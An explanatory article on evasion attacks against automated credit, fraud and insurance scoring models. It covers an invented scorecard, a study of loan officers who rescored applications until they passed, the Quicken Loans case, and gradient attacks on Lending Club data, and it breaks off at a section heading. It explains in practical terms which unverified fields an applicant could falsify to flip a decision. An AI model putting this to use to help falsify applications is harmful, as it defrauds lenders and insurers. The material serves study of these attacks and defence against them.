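# Evasion attacks on automated credit, fraud and insurance decisions

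## How scoring models decide, and what it means to evade one

An evasion attack is a change to the input of a model already built and in use, made to get the answer the attacker wants. In finance the target is usually a scoring model, which is a formula, fitted to past cases, that turns a loan application, a payment or an insurance claim into a number, and the number into a decision. A borrower attempts an evasion attack when he understates his debts on a form because he expects the lower figure to get him approved. So does a thief who keeps the purchases on a stolen card small to avoid setting off the bank's fraud alarm. Both change only the model's input. They don't break into the bank's computers or alter the formula, which still calculates correctly.

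The study of such attacks is part of adversarial machine learning, a field that first focused on spam filters and later turned to image recognition. Some of its terms don't fit loan applications well, mostly because a loan form, unlike a photograph, doesn't contain the evidence needed to verify its contents.

### From application to decision

When someone applies for a credit card, the lender combines the details on the application form with data it can find elsewhere. The resulting record is made up of features, which are items of data such as income, age or the amount already owed. Software calculates some features from others, such as a monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term. The model combines the features into a score, and the lender approves the application if the score is above a cut-off. Fraud models work the same way, except that a high score marks a payment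 as suspicious, and the bank blocks or holds any payment that scores above the cut-off.

Banks set the cut-off based on how much risk they are willing to take, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. They also choose how much weight to give a score and when in the process to use it, so two banks can buy the same model and refuse different people. Under the manual, a bank that uses scores must still collect the documents a loan requires.

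Where each feature comes from matters at least as much for evasion as the model's mathematics. Some features are self-reported, such as a salary that the applicant types in and the lender accepts without checking. The lender may have verified others against a payslip or an identity document. Still others come from records that the applicant doesn't supply, such as a repayment history from a credit bureau (a company that collects borrowers' records from many lenders) or the months of transactions that a bank already holds on its own customer. One file can contain all three kinds. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007) lists the signed application, the borrower's verified identity and the bureau report or score among the usual records behind a card decision.

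Income is an important feature that can go unchecked. The US federal regulation *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay* (eCFR) requires card issuers to consider, before opening an account, whether the consumer can make the minimum payments, given the consumer's income or assets and current obligations. But the official interpretation from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lets issuers meet this requirement by relying "without further inquiry" on the salary, income or assets that an applicant states.

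### An invented scorecard

The scorecard below is invented. Its coefficients make the arithmetic easy and come from no lender. It has two features, both in thousands:

z = 0.5 + 0.9 × monthly income − 0.08 × liabilities

The probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^−z), and the lender approves when that probability is at least 0.80. A probability of 0.80 means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the lender approves when z ≥ 1.386.

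An applicant who earns 2.4 a month and owes 30 scores 0.5 + 2.16 − 2.4 = 0.26, a repayment probability of 56%, and the lender refuses. If the same applicant reports owing 15, the score rises to 1.46 and the probability to 81%, and the lender approves, even though the applicant still owes 30. Assuming the scorecard is accurate for truthful records, a lender that approves a hundred such applicants expects about 19 of them to default, but about 44 will.

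| Case | Income on record | Liabilities on record | Score z | Model's probability | Decision | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful application | 2.4 | 30 | 0.26 | 56% | Refuse | 56% |
| Liabilities understated | 2.4 | 15 | 1.46 | 81% | Approve | 56% |
| Half the debt really paid off | 2.4 | 15 | 1.46 | 81% | Approve | 81% |

The truthful application scores 1.126 below the cut-off. Dividing that gap by each coefficient shows that the applicant could flip the decision by understating liabilities by 14.1 or overstating monthly income by 1.25. Either lie would change the true figure by roughly half, so the easier one to get away with is the one the lender doesn't check. An applicant could inflate their income if the lender gets liabilities from a credit bureau but takes income from the form, or leave out debts if the lender demands payslips but accepts the applicant's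 own list of debts.

Checking one field also limits how much an applicant can gain by lying in the unchecked one. Liabilities cannot fall below zero, so if the lender has verified an income of less than about 0.985 a month, the applicant cannot raise the score to 1.386 by lying about debts.

### What counts as evasion

The standard definitions come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes evasion as making adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters on purpose, often only very slightly, so that a deployed model puts them in a class the attacker chose.

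Evasion and poisoning attacks happen at different times. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process, so the finished model is wrong from the start. In lending, an attacker could plant false repayment histories among the past loans a bank uses to fit its scorecard. An evasion attack happens after training and leaves the model unchanged. It can still affect a later model, because a loan that the bank approved on a false record and then lost money on will probably be in the training data for the next version, even though the borrower only wanted the loan.

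In identity theft, the record may be accurate but belong to someone else. The thief presents a stranger's income and clean repayment history, and the model scores that stranger correctly; the error is about who is applying. The distinction between fraud and evasion is less clear when a model also checks identity. Vassilev and colleagues count as real-world evasion more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020, when several US states used it to screen claims for unemployment benefit. Those attempts can be called either evasion or fraud, since they attacked a model in order to commit benefit fraud.

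Honest improvement is harder to separate from evasion, because it can produce the same record. The last two rows of the table have the same income and liabilities, so the model gives them the same score. In one case the applicant has paid off half the debt and become a better risk, which is the behaviour a lender would like its rules to encourage, but neither feature shows which applicant did so. An intermediate case is an applicant who clears a card balance with a loan from a relative the week before applying and runs it up again afterwards. Every figure on the form is true on the day, but the risk has hardly changed. Strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features in response, treats such behaviour as a game between whoever sets the rule and the applicant.

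Evasion also overlaps with ordinary application fraud, and a false income on a loan form is legally the same lie whether or not a model reads it. Evasion is the narrower idea because the attacker changes the input specifically to affect the model's output. The more the attacker knows about the model, the better they can choose which figure to change and by how much.

### From spam filters to photographs

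*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first work on evasion attacks to 2004, when researchers studied spam filters. It describes as a misconception the 2014 start date often given by people who came to the subject through image recognition. NIST's taxonomy mentions a theoretical forerunner from 1988.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) named fraud detection among the fields where offenders learn to avoid whatever gave them away before. They described classification as a game in which the adversary loses something with each feature he changes and gains if the classifier lets the altered case through, so he acts only when the gain exceeds the total loss. In their example, a spammer will not rewrite a message so far that it no longer sells the product. They also explained that ordinary updating methods fall short because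 they allow for data that drift over time but not for data that change in response to the classifier.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything about the other. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek considered this unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by submitting cases and watching the answers. In simulations with two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, their attacker usually found a disguise that took at most 17% more effort than the easiest possible one. They left open whether outsiders could work out car insurance rate formulas in the same way.

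*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) extended the idea from weighted sums to more complicated models, including neural networks. It treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the input with the lowest suspicion score within a distance d_max of the original. Against a lender, the attacker would look for the highest repayment score achievable with a limited amount of alteration. In the paper's test on malicious PDF files, as few as five to ten changes got almost every file past a linear detector, and an attacker without access to the detector did only slightly worse.

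At about the same time, another group found that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it. They coined the term "adversarial example", and for some years the typical case was an altered image that looked unchanged. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this case misleads people who work with tabular data. In their view, it is unclear whether raising a payment from $200 to $201, or switching the device that sent it from an Android phone to an iPhone, is "imperceptible", and the question may not matter. They focus instead on what the change costs the attacker, as the 2004 work did.

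### What an attacker knows and can change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its coefficients. Few outsiders know this much about a bank's scorecard, though some employees might. Researchers study white-box attacks because they represent the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answer to each submission, or query. Many levels of knowledge lie between these two. For example, an attacker who knows roughly which features count, but not their weights, can train an imitation of the target, called a surrogate model, and use it to prepare inputs before submitting any.

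How much a query reveals depends on the form of the answer. An applicant to the invented lender who sees "56%" learns how far short the application fell, which "refused" alone would not reveal. Three suitably different records with their percentages would be enough to solve for all three numbers in the formula. Withholding scores therefore keeps useful information from an attacker, but a lender cannot hide everything. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because an attacker always knows what the system is for and has some idea of the data it uses. Loan applicants know more than most, since the form lists many of the features and it is obvious that income helps and debt hurts.

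Many experiments are weak evidence about lenders because they use so many queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The spam attacks of Lowd and Meek took far more, with medians between about 9,000 and 261,000 depending on the filter and the list of words. A lender's model probably has fewer features than a spam filter, so it should take fewer queries, but each query is an application with a name and address, and even a few dozen from one person would look odd. This is much less of a problem for anyone with access to the scoring screen, such as a loan officer who can rescore an application with altered entries.

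The features an attacker can change are called mutable. Self-reported income is mutable, but a credit bureau record normally is not. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, adds two limits. Each value must be of a permitted kind, so an age must be a whole number in a sensible range. Related features must also agree. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, and an instalment must match the loan's amount, rate and term. An altered record that obeys all such rules is called feasible. Attacks borrowed from image research often ignore these rules and produce impossible records that would fail a routine data check. A high success rate for such an attack is therefore weak evidence that it would work against a real lender.

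An attacker chooses among the feasible records by cost. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as the gain from a successful attempt minus the cost of altering the record, and assume that the attacker proceeds only if the utility reaches some minimum. Gains vary a great deal in finance, where one fraudulent payment may be worth $200 and another $2,000. A defence that counts these as equal can stop most attacks but still let thieves take most of the money.

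Lowd and Meek proved that if the cost of altering a feature grows in proportion to the size of the change, the lowest-cost attack on a linear score, such as the invented one, alters only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Here the weights are 0.9 for income and 0.08 for debt, so an attacker does better to lie about income unless inventing a thousand of income costs more than 11.25 times as much as concealing a thousand of debt. A payslip check can raise the cost of inventing income that far, because the applicant then needs a forged document. A lender can use the same ratio to decide which fields to verify first. Real costs are probably not proportional, since a small exaggeration costs almost nothing and a large one invites questions, so an attacker has a reason to spread the lie over several fields.

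Raising the cut-off is a poor substitute for checking what applicants state. Biggio and colleagues point out that a slight adjustment of the threshold defeats an input that has only just crossed it, so they assume an attacker who aims well past it. Suppose the invented lender raises its requirement from 0.80 to 0.85, so that z must reach 1.735. Stating liabilities of 15 would no longer be enough to get the loan, but stating 11.5 would. Every honest applicant with a repayment probability between 80% and 85% would also be refused.

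### Two meanings of "a human would reject it"

Evasion is often described as getting a model to accept something that a person would have refused. This human standard is clear enough for photographs, because the picture itself contains what a person needs to judge it. The model misreads the altered picture while, as Vassilev and colleagues write, "humans still recognize it as part of the original class," so anyone who looks at it can correct the model.

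A loan form doesn't show whether its figures are true, so "a human would reject it" can mean two things. It can mean that a person who knew the facts would refuse the loan, which is true under the invented lender's policy for the applicant who owes 30 and writes 15. It can also mean that a reviewer looking at the altered record would refuse it, but there is no reason to think so here. An income of 2.4 and debts of 15 make an ordinary application, and the reviewer, who reads the same two numbers as the model, may well approve it too.

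Dyrmishi and colleagues make a related distinction between semantic preservation, meaning that the altered input still describes the same real situation, and plausibility, meaning that it looks coherent to an expert. Their loan examples show that an input can have one without the other. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field, but it describes a riskier applicant, whom a lender would be right to refuse. A slightly higher income may leave the risk category unchanged but still raise suspicion if it does not fit the stated job or expenses. A reviewer who has only the record can judge plausibility, and so can catch an attacker whose figures conflict but not one whose figures are consistent.

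Kireev and colleagues therefore do not require an adversarial example to keep its original meaning. They reason that an altered record is a real threat if it is feasible and within the attacker's budget, whatever it now appears to describe. Such attacks can be hard to fix by changing the model. On the understated application, the invented scorecard's 81% is the right answer for a person who owes 15, so it is not the kind of error an image classifier makes. A scorecard altered to refuse that record would also refuse people who really do owe 15. Retraining on income and liabilities alone cannot distinguish them from the applicant who owes 30; that requires evidence the applicant did not write, such as a bureau entry or a bank statement.

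## Loan officers who rescored applications until they passed

Loan officers who see the score as soon as they enter an applicant's figures can change an entry and try again. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a large European bank where one little-used system had stored every attempt.

### A bank where the score decided

The data cover 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 loan officers entered at more than 1,000 branches between May 2008 and June 2010. The average application was for €13,700. The bank based its decisions only on hard information, meaning facts that can be recorded as numbers and in principle checked, rather than an officer's impression of the customer. Many people recommended this approach after the financial crisis, reasoning that officers without discretion can't make careless or biased decisions.

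The bank's model combined five partial scores into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). One score came from a credit bureau and one from personal details such as age. Two reflected the customer's account and any earlier loans at the bank. The fifth, the financial score, used the income, costs, assets and liabilities that the officer entered. The rating also determined the interest rate.

Until the end of 2008, an application needed a rating of 14 or better. On 1 January 2009 management, worried about the European economy, tightened the cut-off to 11. An officer could not override a refusal or add a comment in the customer's favour, but could change any entry and ask for a new rating. Berg and colleagues call each rating a scoring trial. The officers ran 442,255 trials, an average of 1.83 per application. At least half of the applications took only one trial, and the maximum was 69.

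Officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid, and another department took over each loan once the officer had made it. On average, the fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a rating by one notch, so officers gained most by getting applications over the cut-off. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least once a week. When it tightened the cut-off, it left their targets unchanged, although fewer customers could pass.

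Officers had to file supporting documents, such as a salary certificate, with each loan agreement, and risk management staff later inspected a random sample. But nobody checked each loan before the bank granted it, and the official systems kept only the last trial. Risk management had a system that stored the earlier trials, but it had rarely used it, and officers generally didn't know it existed.

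### Five trials in thirteen minutes

Berg and colleagues give the full history of one application, for a €4,000 loan on 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11. The customer's stated assets (€1,800) and monthly costs (€1,080) stayed the same throughout.

| Time | Monthly income (€) | Liabilities (€) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | System refuses |
| 4:14:28 pm | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | System refuses |
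| 4:15:00 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects it manually |
| 4:15:31 pm | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | System refuses |
| 4:16:23 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Loan granted |

The extra €50 of income made no difference to the rating, but removing €13,000 of debt moved it the one notch the application needed. The officer then tried €19,000, which was too much, and went back to €10,000. The last four trials took less than two minutes.

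The data do not show what the customer really owed, but the sequence is hard to explain as a series of corrections. An officer who had just learned that the debts were €10,000 had no reason to enter €19,000, and one who had learned that they were €19,000 had no reason to change the figure back. The official record contained only an application with liabilities of €10,000 and a passing rating.

### More trials just below the cut-off

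We can't judge 5,634 officers from one application, so Berg and colleagues looked at whether rescoring was related to the cut-off. The table shows the average number of trials by an application's initial rating.

| First rating | Trials per application, cut-off at 14 | Trials per application, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
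| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of trials jumped between ratings 14 and 15 while the cut-off was 14, and between 11 and 12 after it changed to 11. Applications first rated 12 had passed in 2008, and officers began to rescore them heavily only when that rating meant refusal. Officers made fewer attempts to rescore applications first rated 15, which were now four notches short of passing instead of one.

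The pattern remained after Berg and colleagues controlled for differences between customers, loans and officers. Officers ran roughly 30% more trials when the first rating was a fail. They also ran more trials for larger loans, which paid them more, and slightly fewer for existing customers, whose ratings relied more on account records that officers could not alter.

The changes were mostly in the figures that were easiest to alter. Among applications that failed at first, the financial score rose by an average of 0.188 between the first and last trials, compared with 0.029 among those that passed at first. The credit bureau score and the two scores based on the bank's own records hardly changed. Assets in the group that failed at first rose from 41% of liabilities to 58%. Of the roughly 35,000 applications in that group, only about 16% had a passing rating by the last trial.

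### Correction or manipulation

All of this could still have an innocent explanation, because a refusal is a good reason to recheck a form, and an officer who finds a real mistake ought to fix it. To distinguish honest correction from manipulation, Berg and colleagues looked at which of the 116,969 loans that went ahead defaulted within 12 months.

They imagine two loans with the same final rating, one of which took a single trial and the other four. If the officer on the second loan was correcting mistakes, its rating should be at least as accurate as the first loan's, and the two should be equally likely to default. If the officer was inventing figures, the second borrower is a worse risk than the rating implies, and such loans should default more often.

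Loans that took more than two scoring trials defaulted more often, but mainly at the cut-off rating. When the cut-off was 14, loans with that final rating defaulted in 12.15% of cases after more than two trials and in 7.09% after one or two. After the cut-off moved to 11, the corresponding figures for loans rated 11 were 10.11% and 7.83%. Berg and colleagues found no comparable gap at better ratings. This counts against the idea that customers with messy finances both need more trials and repay less reliably, because such customers should produce a gap at every rating. In 2008, before 11 became the cut-off, the default rates for loans rated 11 were 5.83% and 4.75%, a difference small enough to be chance.

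The comparison may understate the effect. An officer whose application passed after one false change needed only two trials, so that loan is in the group assumed to be free of manipulation.

A less damning explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that officers never invented anything but looked for mistakes only after a refusal and stopped as soon as the application passed. They would then correct the errors that hurt the customer and leave the ones that helped. Loans that barely passed would therefore be riskier than their ratings implied, even though every change was true.

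Other results suggest that officers were not only correcting errors. A true correction adds information, so the change in rating between the first and last trials should help predict default. Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default but the change did not. They also found more defaults when trials followed each other quickly, which leaves little time to check a fact with the customer. Defaults also rose when officers had reduced a customer's recorded liabilities or costs, but not when they had raised income or assets. An officer has to file a document to support added income, but can hide a debt by leaving it out.

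On average across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials, from 1 to 2.63, was associated with a modest rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the default rate. The overall default rate was 2.49%.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the journal version of the study, estimates that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) by 1.5 percentage points. A drop of that size would lower a 10% return to 8.5%. A falsely improved rating can hurt a bank both because the loan is more likely to fail and because the interest rate is too low for the risk.

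The later version also reports that manipulation was widespread among officers, and that poor performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. The 2013 paper had already linked extra trials to a poor recent success rate, but that link almost disappeared in comparisons of the same officer across different periods. Berg and colleagues conclude that a bank that relies on hard information must either remove the incentive to distort it or reliably detect distortion.

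### A query attack by hand

In adversarial machine learning terms, these officers were carrying out a black-box attack. Each trial was a query, and they used the result to choose the next input. They worked by hand, without an algorithm or a surrogate model. Even applications just below the cut-off averaged fewer than three trials after the change, while Lowd and Meek's spam-filter attacks needed thousands of queries.

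The officers needed so few attempts partly because the screen showed them a rating on a 24-point scale rather than just a refusal. Many of the applications they rescored needed to improve by only one notch. The officers also didn't need to find the smallest change that would work, a search that takes up many of the queries in laboratory attacks. They could cut stated debt by €13,000 as long as nobody questioned the result.

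The link between defaults and understated debts also fits Lowd and Meek's result that an attacker weighs a feature's effect on the score against how hard it is to alter. The bank's later inspections probably did little to make hiding debts harder, because checking a sample of filed documents can expose an invented salary more easily than an undisclosed loan.

Scoring applications was the officers' job, so each query took almost no effort and did not look suspicious. An officer could do this without the customer's knowledge. The stored trials were the best evidence of the rescoring, and a bank could have used them to monitor repeated submissions. But the officers thought that nobody was keeping a record of these trials, and they might have been more careful had they known.

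### The complaint against Quicken Loans

In April 2015 the US government sued Quicken Loans, a large mortgage lender in Detroit, and alleged among other things that its employees had entered trial figures to get automated approvals. Quicken denied wrongdoing, and the case was settled without any finding on whether the allegation was true.

The case concerned mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured between September 2007 and December 2011. The FHA, part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), covers the lender's loss if a borrower defaults on an insured loan. Quicken could approve loans for this insurance without prior government review, but had to certify that each one met the rules.

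From July 2008, HUD required lenders to put eligible applications through an automated system that used a HUD algorithm called TOTAL. The algorithm either approved the loan ("Accept/Approve"), subject to conditions such as documents to support the data, or sent it back to the lender ("Refer"). An underwriter, an employee who assesses the risk of a loan, then had to examine each referred application by hand. A false entry that produced an approval would therefore also have kept the application away from the human reviewer most likely to question it.

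According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint and Jury Demand*, Quicken employees entered hypothetical data to find the minimum income or assets that TOTAL would accept. HUD prohibited lenders from manipulating entries to get an approval. But it also required them to resubmit an application if they learned its data were materially wrong, so repeated submissions were not in themselves a breach, and the reason the figures had changed mattered, as it did at the European bank.

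The government's main example was a Minnesota mortgage from September 2008. It alleged that an employee used hypothetical entries to work out what assets the borrower needed, and that Quicken knew she had less than that and waited until her pay arrived that day to verify her bank balance. Her statements showed overdrafts in several months, and she had asked for her $400 application fee back so that she could feed her family. She made five payments before falling behind, and HUD paid a claim of $93,955. On this account, the balance in the file was genuine but a poor guide to her finances, so a reviewer who checked only the document's authenticity would have found nothing wrong.

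Other examples more closely resemble the entries at the European bank. In a Connecticut case, the government alleged that Quicken had entered a monthly income of $3,293 when the borrower's earnings supported no more than $2,700. In a Virginia case, the government alleged that the system had not counted a second mortgage with payments of $296 a month, although the debt appeared on the credit report.

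The Justice Department argued that pay encouraged such conduct. It alleged that Quicken's underwriters received bonuses based on the number of loans they approved, which HUD's rules forbade. Because the FHA bore the loss when a borrower defaulted, Quicken had less reason to object than the European bank, whose officers were costing it money.

Some of the government's own evidence, however, is consistent with incompetence. In 2008 Quicken tested certain underwriters on how to calculate a borrower's income, and only 44% passed. An underwriter who miscalculates income may give the algorithm a false figure, but this is an evasion attack only if someone chose the figure to change the algorithm's decision. The allegation about hypothetical entries therefore matters more, because it describes a search for whatever the algorithm would accept.

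Quicken Loans had sued the government a few days before the complaint, arguing in *The Nation's Highest Ranked Lender in FHA Loan Quality Seeks Relief* (2015) that officials had "cherry picked" a tiny number of mortgages from the nearly 250,000 FHA loans it had closed since 2007. It added that, by the FHA's own figures, it had the lowest default rate of any large FHA lender. A low default rate is evidence that Quicken's lending as a whole was sound, but it doesn't show whether employees manipulated particular applications. The government's examples couldn't show how common such manipulation was, if it happened at all.

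The court dismissed Quicken's suit, and the government's case moved to the same court. In 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan excluded insurance claims from before 23 April 2009 in its *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part*. WBK Firm's *FCA Mortgage Fraud Action Survives Mortgage Lender's Motion to Dismiss* reports that the judge also dropped one of the government's legal theories but refused to dismiss the complaint. A court at this stage has to treat properly stated factual allegations as true, so the ruling did not judge the evidence.

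Quicken and the government settled through mediation in June 2019, and Quicken paid $32.5 million. According to MBA NewsLink's *Quicken, HUD Settle Lawsuit*, $25.5 million was for any losses the government may have suffered and $7 million was interest. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Final Civil Action* (2019) states that Quicken did not admit liability and the government did not concede that its claims were unfounded. Quicken's vice chairman, Bill Emerson, told HousingWire afterwards that the claims were "absolutely bogus". The settlement also resolved allegations about inflated property appraisals and exceptions to the lending rules, so there is no way to tell how much of the money, if any, related to manipulated data.

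## Experiments on Lending Club loan applications

The loan officers at the European bank changed a figure or two, looked at the new rating and tried again. A computer with access to the model can instead calculate which figures to change and in which direction. Researchers have tested many such methods on the same loan records from the US platform Lending Club. The number of successful attacks can vary several hundredfold depending on how researchers treat impossible records.

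### Why Lending Club

Lending Club began as a peer-to-peer lender, a website that matched borrowers with people willing to fund their loans. It published its loan records, and several versions are now on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The original file has 151 fields per loan, including whether the borrower repaid.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared more than 200 models in *TabularBench*. They required datasets that were public, came from real use rather than a simulation, had two possible outcomes and contained rules linking one feature to another. Only five qualified. Lending Club's was the only one about credit, and the others covered botnets, malware, phishing and survival in intensive care.

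However, the records leave out the applicants Lending Club refused, who may have had the strongest reason to alter an application. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), the same three researchers explain that the file contains only loans that Lending Club granted. They train their models to distinguish loans that borrowers fully repaid from loans that Lending Club wrote off, and they count a predicted write-off as a refusal. The file also doesn't show which applicants told the truth, so researchers treat every record as truthful and make the alterations themselves.

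Simonetto and colleagues also warn that most of the prepared versions of the dataset on Kaggle include information that reveals the outcome of the loan. A file might, for example, include the amount a borrower has repaid so far, which the lender can't know when the borrower applies. A model trained on such data looks far more accurate than it would be in use.

### Following the gradient

The gradient of a score is a list of how fast the score rises or falls as each feature increases. For the invented scorecard, the gradient is the two coefficients, 0.9 for income and −0.08 for liabilities. In a neural network, which passes the features through several layers of weighted sums, the gradient differs from one record to the next, so the attacker has to recalculate it after each change to the record. The calculation requires white-box access or a surrogate model.

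Features come in different units, so researchers first put them on a common scale. Suppose one unit on this scale is 1,000 in monthly income or 10,000 in liabilities, so that the coefficients become 0.9 and −0.8. The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses only the signs of these coefficients. It moves every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction helps the attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. If a step takes the record more than a set distance, called the budget, from the original, PGD moves it back within that distance.

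The table shows steps of 0.1 applied to the applicant who earns 2.4 and owes 30. The lender still approves at a score of 1.386.

| Steps taken | Income | Liabilities | Score z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 30 | 0.26 | Refuse |
| 1 | 2.5 | 29 | 0.43 | Refuse |
| 6 | 3.0 | 24 | 1.28 | Refuse |
| 7 | 3.1 | 23 | 1.45 | Approve |

Each step adds 0.17 to the score, 0.09 from income and 0.08 from debt, and the record passes at the seventh step. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 would have to stop after the first step and fail. If the lender has verified the income, the attacker can change only the stated debt and needs fifteen steps to bring it down to 15.

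The attacker carries out all of these steps on their own computer, so the lender sees only the finished application and, unlike the European bank, has no stored trials to inspect.

### Records that cannot exist

An image attack can change each pixel independently, and almost any combination of pixel values is still an image. Loan records are less forgiving.

Gradient attacks can produce invalid values for categories. Software usually stores a category as several columns, one for each option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. If the options for housing are renting, owning and having a mortgage, a tenant is (1, 0, 0). A gradient step of 0.1 might turn that into (0.9, 0.1, 0), which doesn't match any of the options. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) documents the same fault in network-traffic records, where an attack made for images broke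 the rule that each record belongs to exactly one category. The usual fix is to set the largest number to 1 and the others to 0.

Arithmetic is the other difficulty. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the term t in months:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)^36 is 1.43077. The monthly instalment is therefore (10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077) / (1.43077 − 1) = 143.077 / 0.43077 = 332.14.

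If an attack lowers the amount to 9,000 but leaves the instalment at 332.14, the record is inconsistent, because a loan of 9,000 on those terms costs 298.93 a month. Extending the original loan to 60 months would require an instalment of 222.44. If the lender's software calculates the instalment, an applicant can't submit the wrong one. The attacker has to accept the new instalment's effect on the score as well as the new amount's.

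Researchers took several years to build such rules into their attacks. Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) believed that *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* was the first study of attacks on deep learning in finance. They trained a network to reproduce the grades that Lending Club had given 421,095 applications. Changing the features by an average of 1.3% made the network wrong on 95% of the records, but the attacks could alter all 44 numerical features, including the applicant's credit score. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) left out unordered categories. In its tests, FGSM failed on every Lending Club record, while two other gradient methods succeeded on at least 94%. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) set out rules for the Lending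 Club data, including the instalment formula. Ordinary PGD flipped the decision on 22.2% of 4,000 refused applications, but none of the altered records was valid. A version that penalised broken rules succeeded on 9.85%, and a method that searched without gradients did far better. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) described ten levels of attacker knowledge, only some of which included the rules. CAPGD, the 2024 attack from Simonetto and colleagues, repairs the record after every step. Under this attack, one network caught only 6.3% of bad loans, compared with 30.4% when the researchers switched off the repairs.

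*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes learning the rules from the data when nobody has written them down. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses network data, lets the attacker change every feature and lists this as a limitation.

### One attack under three sets of rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rules affect the results by changing only the rules the attack had to follow and keeping the data, model and budget the same. Their benchmark covers Lending Club and three sets of payment records.

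| Dataset | Records | Share of bad cases | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Loans, some of which defaulted |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payments |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments |
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | Card payments with anonymised features |

The researchers sampled a tenth of each dataset and set aside a fifth of that sample for testing, which gave about 26,800 Lending Club test loans. They trained a small neural network, an XGBoost model (a sum of many decision trees, common in the industry) and an ensemble that averages the outputs of those two and a logistic regression. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds, and the counts below are averages over those runs.

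The main attack was CAPGD, run for ten steps with a budget of 0.1, which for a numerical feature means a tenth of a standard deviation. CAPGD doesn't work directly on decision trees, because their scores jump at thresholds instead of changing gradually, so the main results are for the neural network.

Zeng and colleagues compared three protocols. The first let the attack ignore the rules, and the second discarded the invalid records from that attack. The third enforced rules during the attack and had two versions, one in which the attack could change any feature and one in which it could change only mutable features. The table counts a record as a success if it obeys all the rules and the model's decision changed.

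| Dataset | Invalid records thrown out afterwards | Rules enforced during the attack | Rules enforced, mutable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD is not in the table because its features are anonymised and have no known rules to break. It served as a check on the method, and filtering made no difference on it, as expected.

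When an attack on the Lending Club model did not account for the instalment formula, only about 0.1% of the records whose decisions it changed were valid, so filtering out the invalid ones left about four successful attacks. An attack that recalculated the instalment after each step got thousands of records through the same checks. A lender that tested its model by filtering the first attack's results might therefore wrongly conclude that routine data checks were enough protection.

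Limiting the attacker to mutable features increased the number of successes on Lending Club data, even though the attack changed about the same number of decisions. Without the limit, about 73% of the changed decisions belonged to valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed decisions in all. With the limit, the attack changed 2,832 decisions, and every record was valid. The limit probably prevented violations that the instalment repair did not fix, such as a record with more open accounts than total accounts.

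### The overlap between model and attacker

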